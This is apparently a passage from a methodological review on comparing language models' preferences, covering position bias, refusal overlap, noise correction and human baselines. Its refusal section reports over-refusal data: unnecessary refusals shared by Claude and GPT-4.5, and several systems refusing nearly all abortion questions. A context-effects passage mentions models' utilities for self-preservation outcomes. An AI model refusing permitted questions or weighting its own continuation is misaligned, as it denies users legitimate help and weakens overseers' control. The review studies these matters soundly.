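These correlations are all within a model, so they don't measure how similar two models are. A model's two rankings could match perfectly and still be the reverse of another model's. When researchers compare models, dropping neutral answers can leave one model's ranking based on hundreds of comparisons and another's on a few dozen, because neutrality rates vary so much. The ranking based on fewer comparisons will be noisier, which tends to lower the correlation between the two. And if allowing neutral answers can make a relation to capability appear or disappear, it could do the same to a trend in similarity. The team published the models' answers,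 so researchers could check this by correlating the models' rankings under each format.

Neutral answers don't always have such large effects. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option to tests of social bias and found that it rarely changed the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. How often a model chose the neutral option also didn't reliably predict how biased its other answers were. These results may differ from those of Mahajan and colleagues partly because of how many definite answers were left.

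### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

An ordinary forced choice has no option for rating two outcomes as equally good. Mazeika and colleagues argue that some models express indifference by choosing the same letter even when the order of the outcomes is swapped. They found that, on pairs where the model had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored "B".

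In one example, GPT-4o chose between a sum of money and a car. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The constant "A" therefore appeared where the options were close in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supports this interpretation, since it found position bias concentrated in choices between options with similar utilities.

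Mazeika and colleagues also found that averaging the two orders produced utilities that predicted held-out choices much better. They call this strong evidence for indifference, but it seems less decisive than the car example. Averaging removes the effect of a model's habit of picking a particular letter, whether the model is indifferent or has a preference obscured by that habit, so we would expect a better fit in both cases.

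Won and colleagues show that answering with the same letter every time can hide a preference. They asked nine models about 18 dilemmas, with 20 answers for each order of the options, and called a dilemma "position-locked" if the most common letter was the same in both orders.

| Model | Access without reasoning | Position-locked | With reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription tool | 61% | 22% |
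| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct access | 39% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Agent software with a small reasoning budget | 100% | 22% |

DeepSeek's averaged choices were almost exactly 50–50 at first. On a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (a unanimous choice on every one), its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 once it could reason. Won and colleagues argue that the first score could reflect either balanced preferences or a habit of answering with one letter. They don't claim that the second score shows the model's true values.

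Always answering with the same letter probably means indifference for some models but not others. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more expensive the first product in a list could be before a shopping agent stopped favoring it. For models that were sensitive to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so it mainly decided between products the agent rated almost equally. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, it was worth more than 80%. If one of these two models splits its choices evenly between two products, that isn't evidence that it likes both equally.

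### How letter habits affect similarity

Suppose two models have clear preferences on 60 of 100 pairs and agree on 45 of these. On the other 40 pairs, each model always gives the same letter.

| How researchers ask and score | Both models favor "A" | One favors "A", the other "B" |
|---|---|---|
| One order, the same for both models | 85% | 45% |
| Both orders, a tie counts as half a match | 65% | 65% |
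| Both orders, tied pairs dropped | 75% | 75% |
| Both orders, a shared tie counts as a match | 85% | 85% |

If each question is asked in only one order, the shared habit adds 40 matches, while opposite habits add none. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore look very different on questions where neither has a preference. Asking in both orders stops the result from depending on which letter each model favors, but the researcher still has to decide how to score the ties. Counting ties as matches makes sense if both models are really indifferent. If a letter habit is hiding their preferences, the 75% figure is safer, although it covers only 60 of the 100 pairs.

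A mild tendency to favor the first or second option does little to raise agreement between models. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to compare two persuaders in a random order. Twelve picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. Two otherwise unrelated models that both pick the second option 60% of the time would agree on 52% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

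Such a habit also explains little of the agreement between models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026). The three models in that study agreed with one another about 80% of the time and with people 70% of the time. All three favored the second of two responses, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest lean, chose it just over 60% of the time. That lean is too small to account for most of the gap between 80% and 70%.

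A strong habit of picking the first or second text can greatly change how often two models agree. In the data behind *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. Two unrelated choosers that each picked the first text 92% of the time would agree on 85% of questions, while one at 11% and one at 92% would agree on only 17%. These habits can also be unstable. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

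Averaging over both orders of the options removes position bias, but it also makes preferences look weaker. Llama 3.1 70B favored its own product descriptions in 83% of cases where it chose the same text in both orders. But its choice depended on position in 72% of comparisons, and including these lowered the figure to 63%.

Comparisons between models should therefore distinguish disagreements from differences in preference strength. Won and colleagues did this by counting the dilemmas on which two models favored opposite options. Such disagreements made up 73% to 88% of the measured distance between Grok 3 and five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. When DeepSeek chose entirely by answer letter, it favored neither option on any dilemma, so it never favored the opposite option from another model, even though it didn't agree with any of them.

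### Do models refuse the same questions?

Models from different developers often refuse the same topics, but the overlap on particular questions is far from complete. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found that all the models it tested refused more often on sensitive subjects, such as chemical risks. OpenAI's o3 gave many more flat refusals, while Claude models usually included some explanation.

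The clearest figures on overlap come from *FalseReject* (2025), which studied unnecessary refusals rather than questions about values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused 77% of those that Claude refused. Of the prompts that at least one model refused, both therefore refused about 56%. To interpret the 67%, we would also need Claude's overall refusal rate. If Claude refused 67% of all the prompts, the overlap would be no greater than chance.

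Refusals on political questions can overlap almost completely for some pairs of models and hardly at all for others. When Timoneda's users asked about abortion without first revealing their views, the systems from Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek refused 98% to 100% of the time, and OpenAI's refused 2% of the time. A study of only the first five systems would find strong overlap on abortion and miss that OpenAI's system differs. On Catalan independence, refusal rates across all users ranged from near zero for OpenAI's system to 35% for DeepSeek's and 100% for Google's.

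Some refusals depend on the developer's home region. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from elsewhere. Others are specific to one politician. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku declined to predict Kamala Harris's favorability but not Donald Trump's.

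Context can also change the overlap. Barmettler asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. Given a brief summary in German, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, while most of the other models answered every question. With the full official text, Gemini refused only 13% of the time. Grok 4.20's refusal rate instead rose from under 9% with the brief German summary to 22–27% with longer texts.

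These studies provide evidence that models tend to avoid the same subjects, with large exceptions. But refusal rates alone can't show whether two models refuse the same questions, and none of the studies reports how often pairs of models refuse the same value questions compared with the rate expected by chance.

### Reporting refusal overlap separately

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates alongside scores for the answers models give. When comparing two models, researchers can also report how many questions both answered, how many only one refused, and how many both refused. They should report similarity on the questions both models answered as a separate figure, with the number of questions it covers.

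In the worked example, the two models both refused 60 questions, but they would have shared only about 36 refusals if their refusals had been unrelated. Reporting only the 80% figure would hide the chance-level agreement on the other questions, and reporting only the 50% figure would hide the overlap in refusals.

Neutral answers need a separate count from refusals, because "equal" may express a preference judgment and a refusal gives none. Replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer also need their own count. Kashif and colleagues found such disclaimers in 28 of 160 answers about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Refusals showed the opposite pattern, so combining them with disclaimers would have partly hidden both differences.

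Researchers should also check whether a model refuses the same questions when they change the order of the options. Two models' refusals can't be expected to overlap more than each model's own refusals do from one order to another. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that changing only the position of the answers made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items, even though its overall abstention rate barely changed.

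## Noise, context and mixed orderings within one model

A model's reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of its utilities, each using fresh answers. If that correlation is only 0.5, a low correlation with another model's utilities is weak evidence that the two models' preferences differ, because even repeated measurements of the same model differ substantially. Differences in reliability can therefore create a trend in similarity, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect.

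### How noise lowers a correlation

Write the measured utility of outcome i as the model's true utility plus an error:

u′ᵢ = uᵢ + eᵢ

"True" means only the average that the measurements would approach after many repetitions. If the errors are random, two measurements of the same model have only u in common, so their covariance is Var(u). Each measurement has a variance of Var(u) + Var(e). The reliability is therefore

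R = Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

A second model has measured utilities v′ᵢ = vᵢ + fᵢ. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, they don't change the covariance between the two lists. But the errors do increase both variances, from Var(u) to Var(u)/R₁ and from Var(v) to Var(v)/R₂. Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

This is Charles Spearman's attenuation formula. The table applies it to models whose true correlation is always 0.9.

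| Pair of models | Reliabilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A weak and a strong model | 0.5 and 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Two strong models | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.86 |

A heat map of these correlations, sorted by capability, would get steadily brighter toward the most capable models, much like the reported rise in similarity. The element-wise standard deviation would also fall, because smaller random errors would spread the models' utilities less at each outcome. Since both results would appear under this explanation, their agreement doesn't rule it out.

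### Could noise explain the trend with capability?

Findings from Mazeika and colleagues suggest that weaker models' utilities contain more noise. More capable models are more decisive, and they more often keep the same preference when the order of the options is swapped. A utility function also predicts their choices better. They form fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1% of randomly sampled triples are cycles, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair.

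The direction of the effect is right, but its size is less certain. Each outcome appears in about 36 of the 8,965 pairs that a model answers, which averages out a lot of noise. Suppose each choice depends on the gap between two utilities plus an unrelated effect specific to that pair. A rough calculation then gives a reliability of 0.5 only if the fitted utilities predict fewer than 60% of held-out choices. At 75%, reliability would be about 0.9. Noise of this kind could therefore account for a large difference only among models that choose almost at random. The smallest models in the study, such as Qwen2.5 0.5B, may plausibly do so, but mid-sized models are much less likely to.

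Other errors don't average out over pairs. If the wording of an outcome makes it sound unusually attractive, that outcome gains an advantage in all 36 of its comparisons. Repeating the same prompts won't reveal this error, because it appears in both measurements. Researchers have to change the wording to detect it, so readers can interpret a reliability figure only if they know what changed between the two measurements.

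There are several ways to test whether noise explains the trend:

- Measure every model twice from the beginning, divide each observed correlation by √(R₁R₂), and see whether the corrected correlations still rise with capability.
- Ask the weak models about many more pairs. If noise is hiding their similarity, it should become visible.
- Throw away answers from the strong models until their reliability matches that of the weak ones. If the strong models are still more similar, noise isn't the whole explanation.

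A less resource-intensive version of the first test splits one model's pairs into two random halves and fits utilities to each. If the two sets of utilities correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is about 2h/(1 + h), because doubling the data halves the error variance. For example, a correlation of 0.82 implies a reliability of 0.90.

### When the correction overshoots

Dividing by √(R₁R₂) assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated. But the models usually receive the same prompts, which can push their answers in the same direction. If ρₑ is the correlation between their errors, then

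observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂) + ρₑ√((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Reliability of both models | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The corrected correlation for the weak models is above 1, which is impossible. The correction also creates a false trend in which similarity falls sharply as capability increases.

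This could easily happen if researchers estimate reliability by comparing two wordings, then compare the models within one wording. Any effect of the wording then counts as error in the reliability estimate but as agreement in the correlation between models. A simple solution is to compare the first model's utilities under one wording with the second model's under the other. This removes the shared effect, so the original formula applies.

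### How stable are one model's utilities?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions from English into six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Korean. They also added typos, changed the punctuation and capitalization, rephrased the questions, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with alternatives such as "Red" and "Blue". They report high correlations between the versions in every case.

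The team also placed the question after a long, unrelated software engineering task. They tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as the prompt included more of the task over ten steps, and the utilities barely drifted. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99, while the number of answers per question mattered more.

These checks are good evidence that the two models' overall rankings don't depend on surface details. They are less useful for testing whether noise explains convergence, because that explanation is mainly about the weakest models, such as the small Qwen and Llama models. The easy items in the outcome set also raise these correlations, which could hide a change in a model's views on taxes between languages.

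Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found much less consistency in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers inferred which of 301 values it preferred. They then asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values it preferred most. The value preferences inferred from a model's choices correlated only weakly with those in its arguments.

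This correlation may be weak partly because of measurement noise. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers to the same prompts, OLMo 7B's value preferences varied a lot from one sample to the next. They suggest this may explain why its long and short answers also had little in common. Models with alignment training were generally more consistent across samples than the versions without it, so training can change reliability as well as preferences.

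### How deployment context changes preferences

People usually present a model with choices as part of a writing task, not as standalone questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested how much the writing task affects these choices. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and in a neutral setting with no writing task. Each prompt named the writing task before and after the options, and the model could reason for up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing.

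In the first experiment, each model answered 126,000 prompts comparing 15 countries on four subjective traits and two with more objective answers, such as life expectancy. For each trait, the study then tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. They differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

In two control experiments on Llama 70B, paraphrasing the prompts produced significant differences in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, about as many as expected by chance. Changing the context produced significant differences in 22 of 60 tests.

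The second experiment fitted utilities for 50 outcomes, using 122,500 answers per model. Over the whole list, a model's rankings in two contexts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. This high correlation partly reflects the list's wide range, from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the order changed much more within some subjects. For the 14 outcomes about saving or extending human lives in different regions, Qwen's correlation fell to 0.42 between its two most different contexts. Mistral's fell to 0.40 on self-preservation, although that category has only four outcomes, so swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

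*LLMs Contain Multitudes* also examined exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The monetary value of a human life changed by a factor of 1.89. These ratios are fragile because they depend on the study's zero point, "no change". If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, their ratio is 2. Moving "no change" up by 0.5 raises the ratio to 3, and moving it down by 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.67. A small shift in the utility of "no change" can therefore change every exchange rate without changing how the model ranks the other 49 outcomes.

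Reasoning seems to amplify some of these effects. When Qwen had to answer immediately, as models did in *Utility Engineering*, its median exchange-rate shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and its average rank correlation between contexts rose to 0.98. But Llama 70B's country preferences differed significantly in 41 of 60 tests without reasoning, compared with 22 with reasoning. Without reasoning, its answers were also more consistent when the two countries swapped positions, which makes real differences between contexts easier to detect.

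The same issue complicates the study's finding that Claude was the most sensitive to context and Llama 8B the least. In the utility experiment, 33% of Claude's rank changes were significant, compared with 12% of Llama 8B's, but the average change was almost the same size, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama 8B. Claude's rank changes may have been easier to distinguish from noise without being larger. Its exchange rates did change more, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69 for Llama 8B.

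### Does context matter more than the choice of model?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives only a partial answer because it doesn't report correlations between models' preferences. On the subjective traits, Llama 70B ranked countries in the Global North an average of 2.68 places above those in the Global South in the neutral setting, but only 0.67 places above them when writing a vlog script. The change in context greatly reduced Llama's preference for the Global North but didn't reverse it, whereas Mistral, Qwen and Claude favored the Global South overall.

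A separate experiment measured emotion and personality in essays and other texts by nine models. On average, the model and the context each explained about 40% of the variation in scores, and the remaining 20% depended on the combination of the two. However, emotion and personality in a text are not preferences, and most of the differences were small.

The study's published utilities, from five models in five contexts, would allow a direct comparison. Among the 25 utility vectors, 50 pairs come from the same model in different contexts and 50 from different models in the same context. If the first group isn't clearly more similar than the second, a comparison in a single context is weak evidence of which models have similar preferences in general. Repeating the calculation within each subject would be best, since the extreme outcomes would raise the average similarity of both groups.

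Contexts can also create the shared errors that make the attenuation correction overshoot. All five models moved toward the Global South in the vlog setting and toward the Global North in the neutral one. Two models will therefore look more similar if both are tested in the same setting than if each is tested in a different one. But context isn't noise if the goal is to learn how models behave in a particular use, such as writing news, because the shift is part of that behavior.

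### Inconsistencies that one ordering can't explain

So far, we have assumed that each model has one list of utilities in a given context, plus some noise. Chawla and colleagues tested this assumption on four tasks, using seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more residents, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair.

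If a model's choices come from one ordering with the same amount of noise for every item, they should follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Random variation will cause some violations. To estimate how many, the researchers fitted a flexible curve relating the gap between two items' average win rates to the probability of choosing one over the other, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

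The real answers violated the rule more than the simulated ones in nearly every case. The excess remained when the researchers analyzed each wording and option order separately, so differences in wording and order can't be the only cause. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

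A model that fails this test may still have a single ordering. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate amount of noise for each outcome, and differences in noise can also break the rule. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 3. The model picks x over y more than 99.9% of the time and y over z 63% of the time. The rule requires it to pick x over z at least 99.9% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because in a Thurstonian model with independent noise the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

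### Mixing several orderings

Several consistent orderings can combine to produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses the orderings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y equally often. It then picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time.

Chawla and colleagues describe this kind of chooser with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(x over y) = Σ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))) ]

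For each question, the chooser picks ordering k with probability πₖ. Then, with probability αₖ, it flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the strengths θₖ. The coin flips represent cases where a model chooses at random because it can't or won't decide. The fit allows up to five orderings.

To test whether the extra orderings are useful, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those pairs. The mixture predicted them as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, with the largest improvements on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

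The results for the car dilemmas are below. The effective number of orderings is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. The excess violation is the average amount by which choice probabilities fall short of the rule, beyond what the simulations predict.

| Model | Effective number of orderings | Excess violation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 0.086 |
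| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 0.086 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 0.078 |

The two columns don't correspond closely. GPT-OSS has the smallest excess violation but the second-highest number of orderings, and Gemma 4 violates the rule even though the fit gives it only one ordering. Mixed orderings therefore can't fully explain the violations.

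A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Population is a matter of fact, so this looks like confusion rather than a difference in values.

### What an average ranking can hide

A small change in how a model mixes orderings can make it look very similar to another model or very different from it. Suppose three models use the ordering w-x-y-z and its reverse in different proportions.

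| Model | Uses w-x-y-z | Uses the reverse | Average ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | w-x-y-z |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | w-x-y-z |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | z-y-x-w |

Models 1 and 2 have a rank correlation of 1, although model 2 uses the opposite ordering 40% of the time. Models 2 and 3 have a rank correlation of −1, although they contain the same two orderings. If each model answers a question once, models 2 and 3 agree 48% of the time, while two separate copies of model 2 agree 52% of the time. The correlation therefore falls from 1 to −1 when agreement falls by only four percentage points. Reporting the agreement between single answers would show how small this difference is.

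In the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues found that Gemma 4 tended to spare children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. They also fitted the mixture to human answers. The most common human ordering, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's (Spearman correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, ranked doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% was unrelated to Gemma 4's ordering. A single human ranking would have hidden the minority ordering that reversed the main pattern.

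Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar average rankings, although some of their component orderings disagreed. Some of the component orderings of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS agreed, even though their average rankings were dissimilar. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 had almost unrelated average rankings (correlation 0.06), and neither of Gemma 3's main orderings matched Gemma 4's pattern or the human alternative.

The overlap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Each model has up to five orderings, so there are up to 25 pairs to compare. Even if every pair were unrelated, the highest of 25 correlations over 50 items would average about 0.28. Fitting more orderings to each model will therefore tend to increase the number that the two appear to share.

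DeepSeek-R1's fit is also close to the five-ordering limit, where the method is less accurate. When the researchers simulated choosers with known orderings, the method recovered up to three orderings well but five less well, especially when the orderings were similar. It also failed when most answers were random. In one test with five orderings, the recovered strengths correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, but the errors were larger for the rarer orderings. On the real car dilemmas, Qwen 2.5's fit failed the checks that the software had reached a stable answer.

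A deeper limitation is that the data don't show which ordering produced an answer. Each answer comes from a separate prompt, and the fit uses only the total number of wins for each pair. The orderings are inferred from the pattern of choice probabilities, so anything else that creates the same pattern can look like an extra ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could do this. Pooling different wordings could too, since half of the prompts asked the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. Researchers could test for separate orderings more directly by asking several questions in one conversation. If the model picks an ordering at the start and keeps to it, its choice to spare a child in one dilemma should predict which person it spares in the next.

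## Null baselines for claims of convergence

A correlation of 0.7 between two models' utilities is hard to interpret without a null baseline, which is the correlation we would expect if the claimed convergence were absent. The right baseline depends on which explanation the researcher wants to rule out. A correlation of 0.7 is strong evidence that the models' utilities are related, but it may not be evidence that the models agree on anything beyond which outcomes are good and which are bad.

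The table runs roughly from the weakest baseline to the most demanding. The last row is a ceiling, not something to beat.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random utilities | The number of outcomes | The utilities are related in some way |
| Outcomes shuffled within a model | Each model's own set of utilities | The same, for any measure and any zero point |
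| Outcomes shuffled within classes | Agreement on which outcomes are good, bad or contested | The models also agree within those classes |
| The common profile | Everything the average model prefers | This pair shares something specific |
| People answering the same questions | Ordinary human agreement | Models are more alike than people |
| The same model measured twice | Everything except measurement noise | (Upper reference) |

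### Random utilities and full shuffles

If two lists of n utilities are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For 500 outcomes, the standard deviation is 0.045, which gives the 95% range of −0.09 to 0.09 used earlier. Twenty-three random choosers form 253 pairs, and the highest correlation among those pairs would typically be about 0.13.

Almost any two models will exceed this baseline. If a shared distinction between good and bad outcomes accounts for just a tenth of the variance in each model's utilities, it produces a correlation of 0.10 by itself. On a list that includes both asteroid strikes and cures for diseases, that distinction will account for far more than a tenth.

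A permutation test uses the models' real utilities instead of random numbers. The researcher leaves the first model's list alone, shuffles the second model's utilities among the outcomes, and computes the similarity again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pair) / (K + 1)

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so p can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001. A researcher who tests all 253 pairs with a Bonferroni correction needs a p of at most 0.05/253, which takes at least 5,059 shuffles per pair.

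For Pearson correlation, a full shuffle gives the same range as random utilities, about ±0.09, so it is no harder to beat. Shuffling is more useful for other measures, such as cosine similarity. In the six-outcome example, adding 3 to every utility inflated the cosine to 0.98. Shuffling doesn't change a vector's average, so the shuffled pairs would still have an average cosine of 0.86, which would reveal the inflation.

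### Shuffling within classes

A full shuffle can give the fall in poverty the asteroid's utility, a preference no sensible model would have. A more demanding test shuffles utilities only among outcomes in the same class, such as good, bad or contested. The shuffled model still prefers good outcomes to bad ones, but its preferences within each class are random.

In the six-outcome example, the two models have opposite utilities for all four policies, but their cosine is 0.84 because they agree on poverty (2 and 2) and the asteroid (−2 and −2). Only 24 of the 720 ways to arrange the second model's utilities give a cosine at least that high. The p-value for a full shuffle is therefore 24/720, or 0.03, so the models' similarity is significant at the usual 5% level.

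Those 24 arrangements are the ones we get by shuffling only the four policies and leaving poverty and the asteroid in place. The policies' utilities average zero, so on average they add nothing to the sum of products, and the average cosine is 8/8.68 = 0.92. The observed 0.84 is the lowest of all 24, so the models are less similar than we would expect if they agreed only about what is good and bad.

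The same is true of longer lists. On the earlier list of 100 policies, 10 disasters and 10 windfalls, for example, two models with unrelated distinctive preferences have an expected correlation of 0.69.

| Shuffle | Average correlation | Middle 95% of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 outcomes | 0 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| Within policies, disasters and windfalls | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.68 |

The observed 0.69 is far outside the first range but barely outside the second. The models do share some preferences among the policies, but much less than the comparison with the full shuffle suggests.

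If the classes are too broad, they still contain easy comparisons. For example, two models would get credit for both preferring $500,000 to $10 if those sums were in one large class of good outcomes. One solution is to keep obvious orderings like this one fixed, as with poverty and the asteroid, and shuffle everything else.

If the classes are too narrow, some items have nothing to be shuffled with. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* had this problem when it compared which sentences models and people picked from a document. Its baseline replaced each sentence with another of similar position and length. When "similar" meant within 5% on both, more than a quarter of the sentences had no replacement but themselves. At 10%, that fell to 4.3%. Two leading models agreed with each other more than two readers did at 5%, 10% and 20%, but the gap grew from 0.07 to 0.25, so the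 size of an effect can depend heavily on how wide the classes are.

The same study shows why researchers should test a baseline on choosers known to be unrelated. An early version of its resampling procedure sometimes picked the same replacement sentence twice, which shrank the sets and made unrelated choosers appear to agree. With this error, two pairs of simple text-ranking procedures seemed more alike than two human readers. After the correction, every pair that included a random chooser scored within 0.006 of zero. A preference study could run a similar check by adding artificial models whose choices depend only on each outcome's class.

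### The common profile

Even class shuffling leaves some shared preferences unexplained, because most models may favor the same contested policies. To test whether two models share more than this consensus, researchers can compare them with simulated models that each combine the common profile with independently generated preferences of their own. Like other corrections for a consensus, this baseline is useful for studying individual pairs, such as two models from one developer, but not for testing whether all models are converging.

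Making this kind of baseline stricter can sharply reduce the number of apparent links. In *The One-Word Census*, the number fell from 259 pairs to none.

### How alike are people?

A human baseline instead tests whether the similarity between models is unusual. The best-known evidence on how alike human value rankings are comes from *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001). People in 63 nations rated the importance of values such as honesty, wealth and social justice as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz and Bardi grouped 45 of the values into ten broad types and compared each nation's average ratings with the average of the other nations.

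| Samples | Nations | Mean correlation with the other nations |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or nearly so | 13 | 0.92 |
| Schoolteachers | 56 | 0.90 |
| College students | 54 | 0.91 |

On average, benevolence ranked first and power ranked last in all three sets of samples. Correlations of about 0.9 between models from different companies on these ten values would not be remarkable by this standard.

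The comparison has to use the same statistic, however. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation with an average, which is smoother than any single nation. If nations differ independently around a shared profile, a correlation of 0.92 with the average of 12 others implies a correlation of about 0.86 between two nations. A correlation between two models should be compared with the 0.86.

These are also averages over at least 100 people per sample, so most individual differences cancel out. Two random people from those nations would have much less similar rankings. And with only ten values, unrelated rankings can correlate substantially by chance. About 95% of their correlations fall between −0.65 and 0.65.

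Two groups can disagree even when their average ratings are highly correlated. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, for example, and students more about pleasure and achievement. The African student samples had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide average but 0.94 with one another, partly because they put conformity first. An average over all pairs would have hidden this group's difference from the rest. Some of the group's data were unreliable, however.

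Part of the agreement may also come from the questions. Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the survey into random halves that measured the same ten types with different items. After a correction for length, the two halves' average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.82, lower than the correlation between nations that answered the same items. When models answer an identical list, its quirks likewise affect all of their answers.

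### People and models on the same items

The most direct human baseline comes from asking people the same questions as the models. Machidon did this for moral judgments and found that human annotators agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, and frontier models 91.2% of the time. Corrected for chance with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, the figures were 0.755 and 0.815. The models were only slightly more alike than the people, though 91% agreement might sound like strong evidence of convergence without that comparison.

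The results are more lopsided for reasons than for verdicts. Russo and colleagues found that the ten values models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations of moral dilemmas, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. A human baseline for verdicts therefore doesn't apply to the reasons behind them.

*EigenBench* (2025) had seven people judge the kindness of eight models' responses by the same criteria its model judges used. It reports an average distance of 0.3133 between two people's scores and 0.3130 between a person's and a model's, and concludes that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate one another. But its formula for the first figure averages over 49 pairs, including seven that pair a person with themselves at a distance of zero. Leaving out those seven raises the average distance between people to 0.37, so the models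 were closer to the people than the people were to one another.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because a chooser that resembles the average person will usually be closer to each individual than another individual is. Suppose any two people's utilities correlate at 0.25, and people differ independently around a shared profile. The average of a large crowd then correlates at 0.5 with each person. Two models that both reproduced this average would correlate at 1 with each other, four times the correlation between two people, even if neither had any preferences beyond ordinary human ones.

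Models can therefore have more similar preferences than individual people do just by imitating the average person. A second human baseline helps separate this from other kinds of convergence. Researchers can divide the people into random groups, average each group's utilities, and correlate the averages. If models are more alike than individuals but no more alike than the group averages, imitating the average person is enough to explain the result.

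The amount of data per model and per person should also match. A model's utility vector usually summarizes thousands of answers, while a person might answer only 50 questions. The person's vector will be noisier, which lowers the human baseline and makes the models look unusually similar. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, the models' sets contained their top choices, while each reader's set was a random sample of everything the reader had marked. Building the models' sets the same way as the readers' reduced the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from five times the human level to three times.

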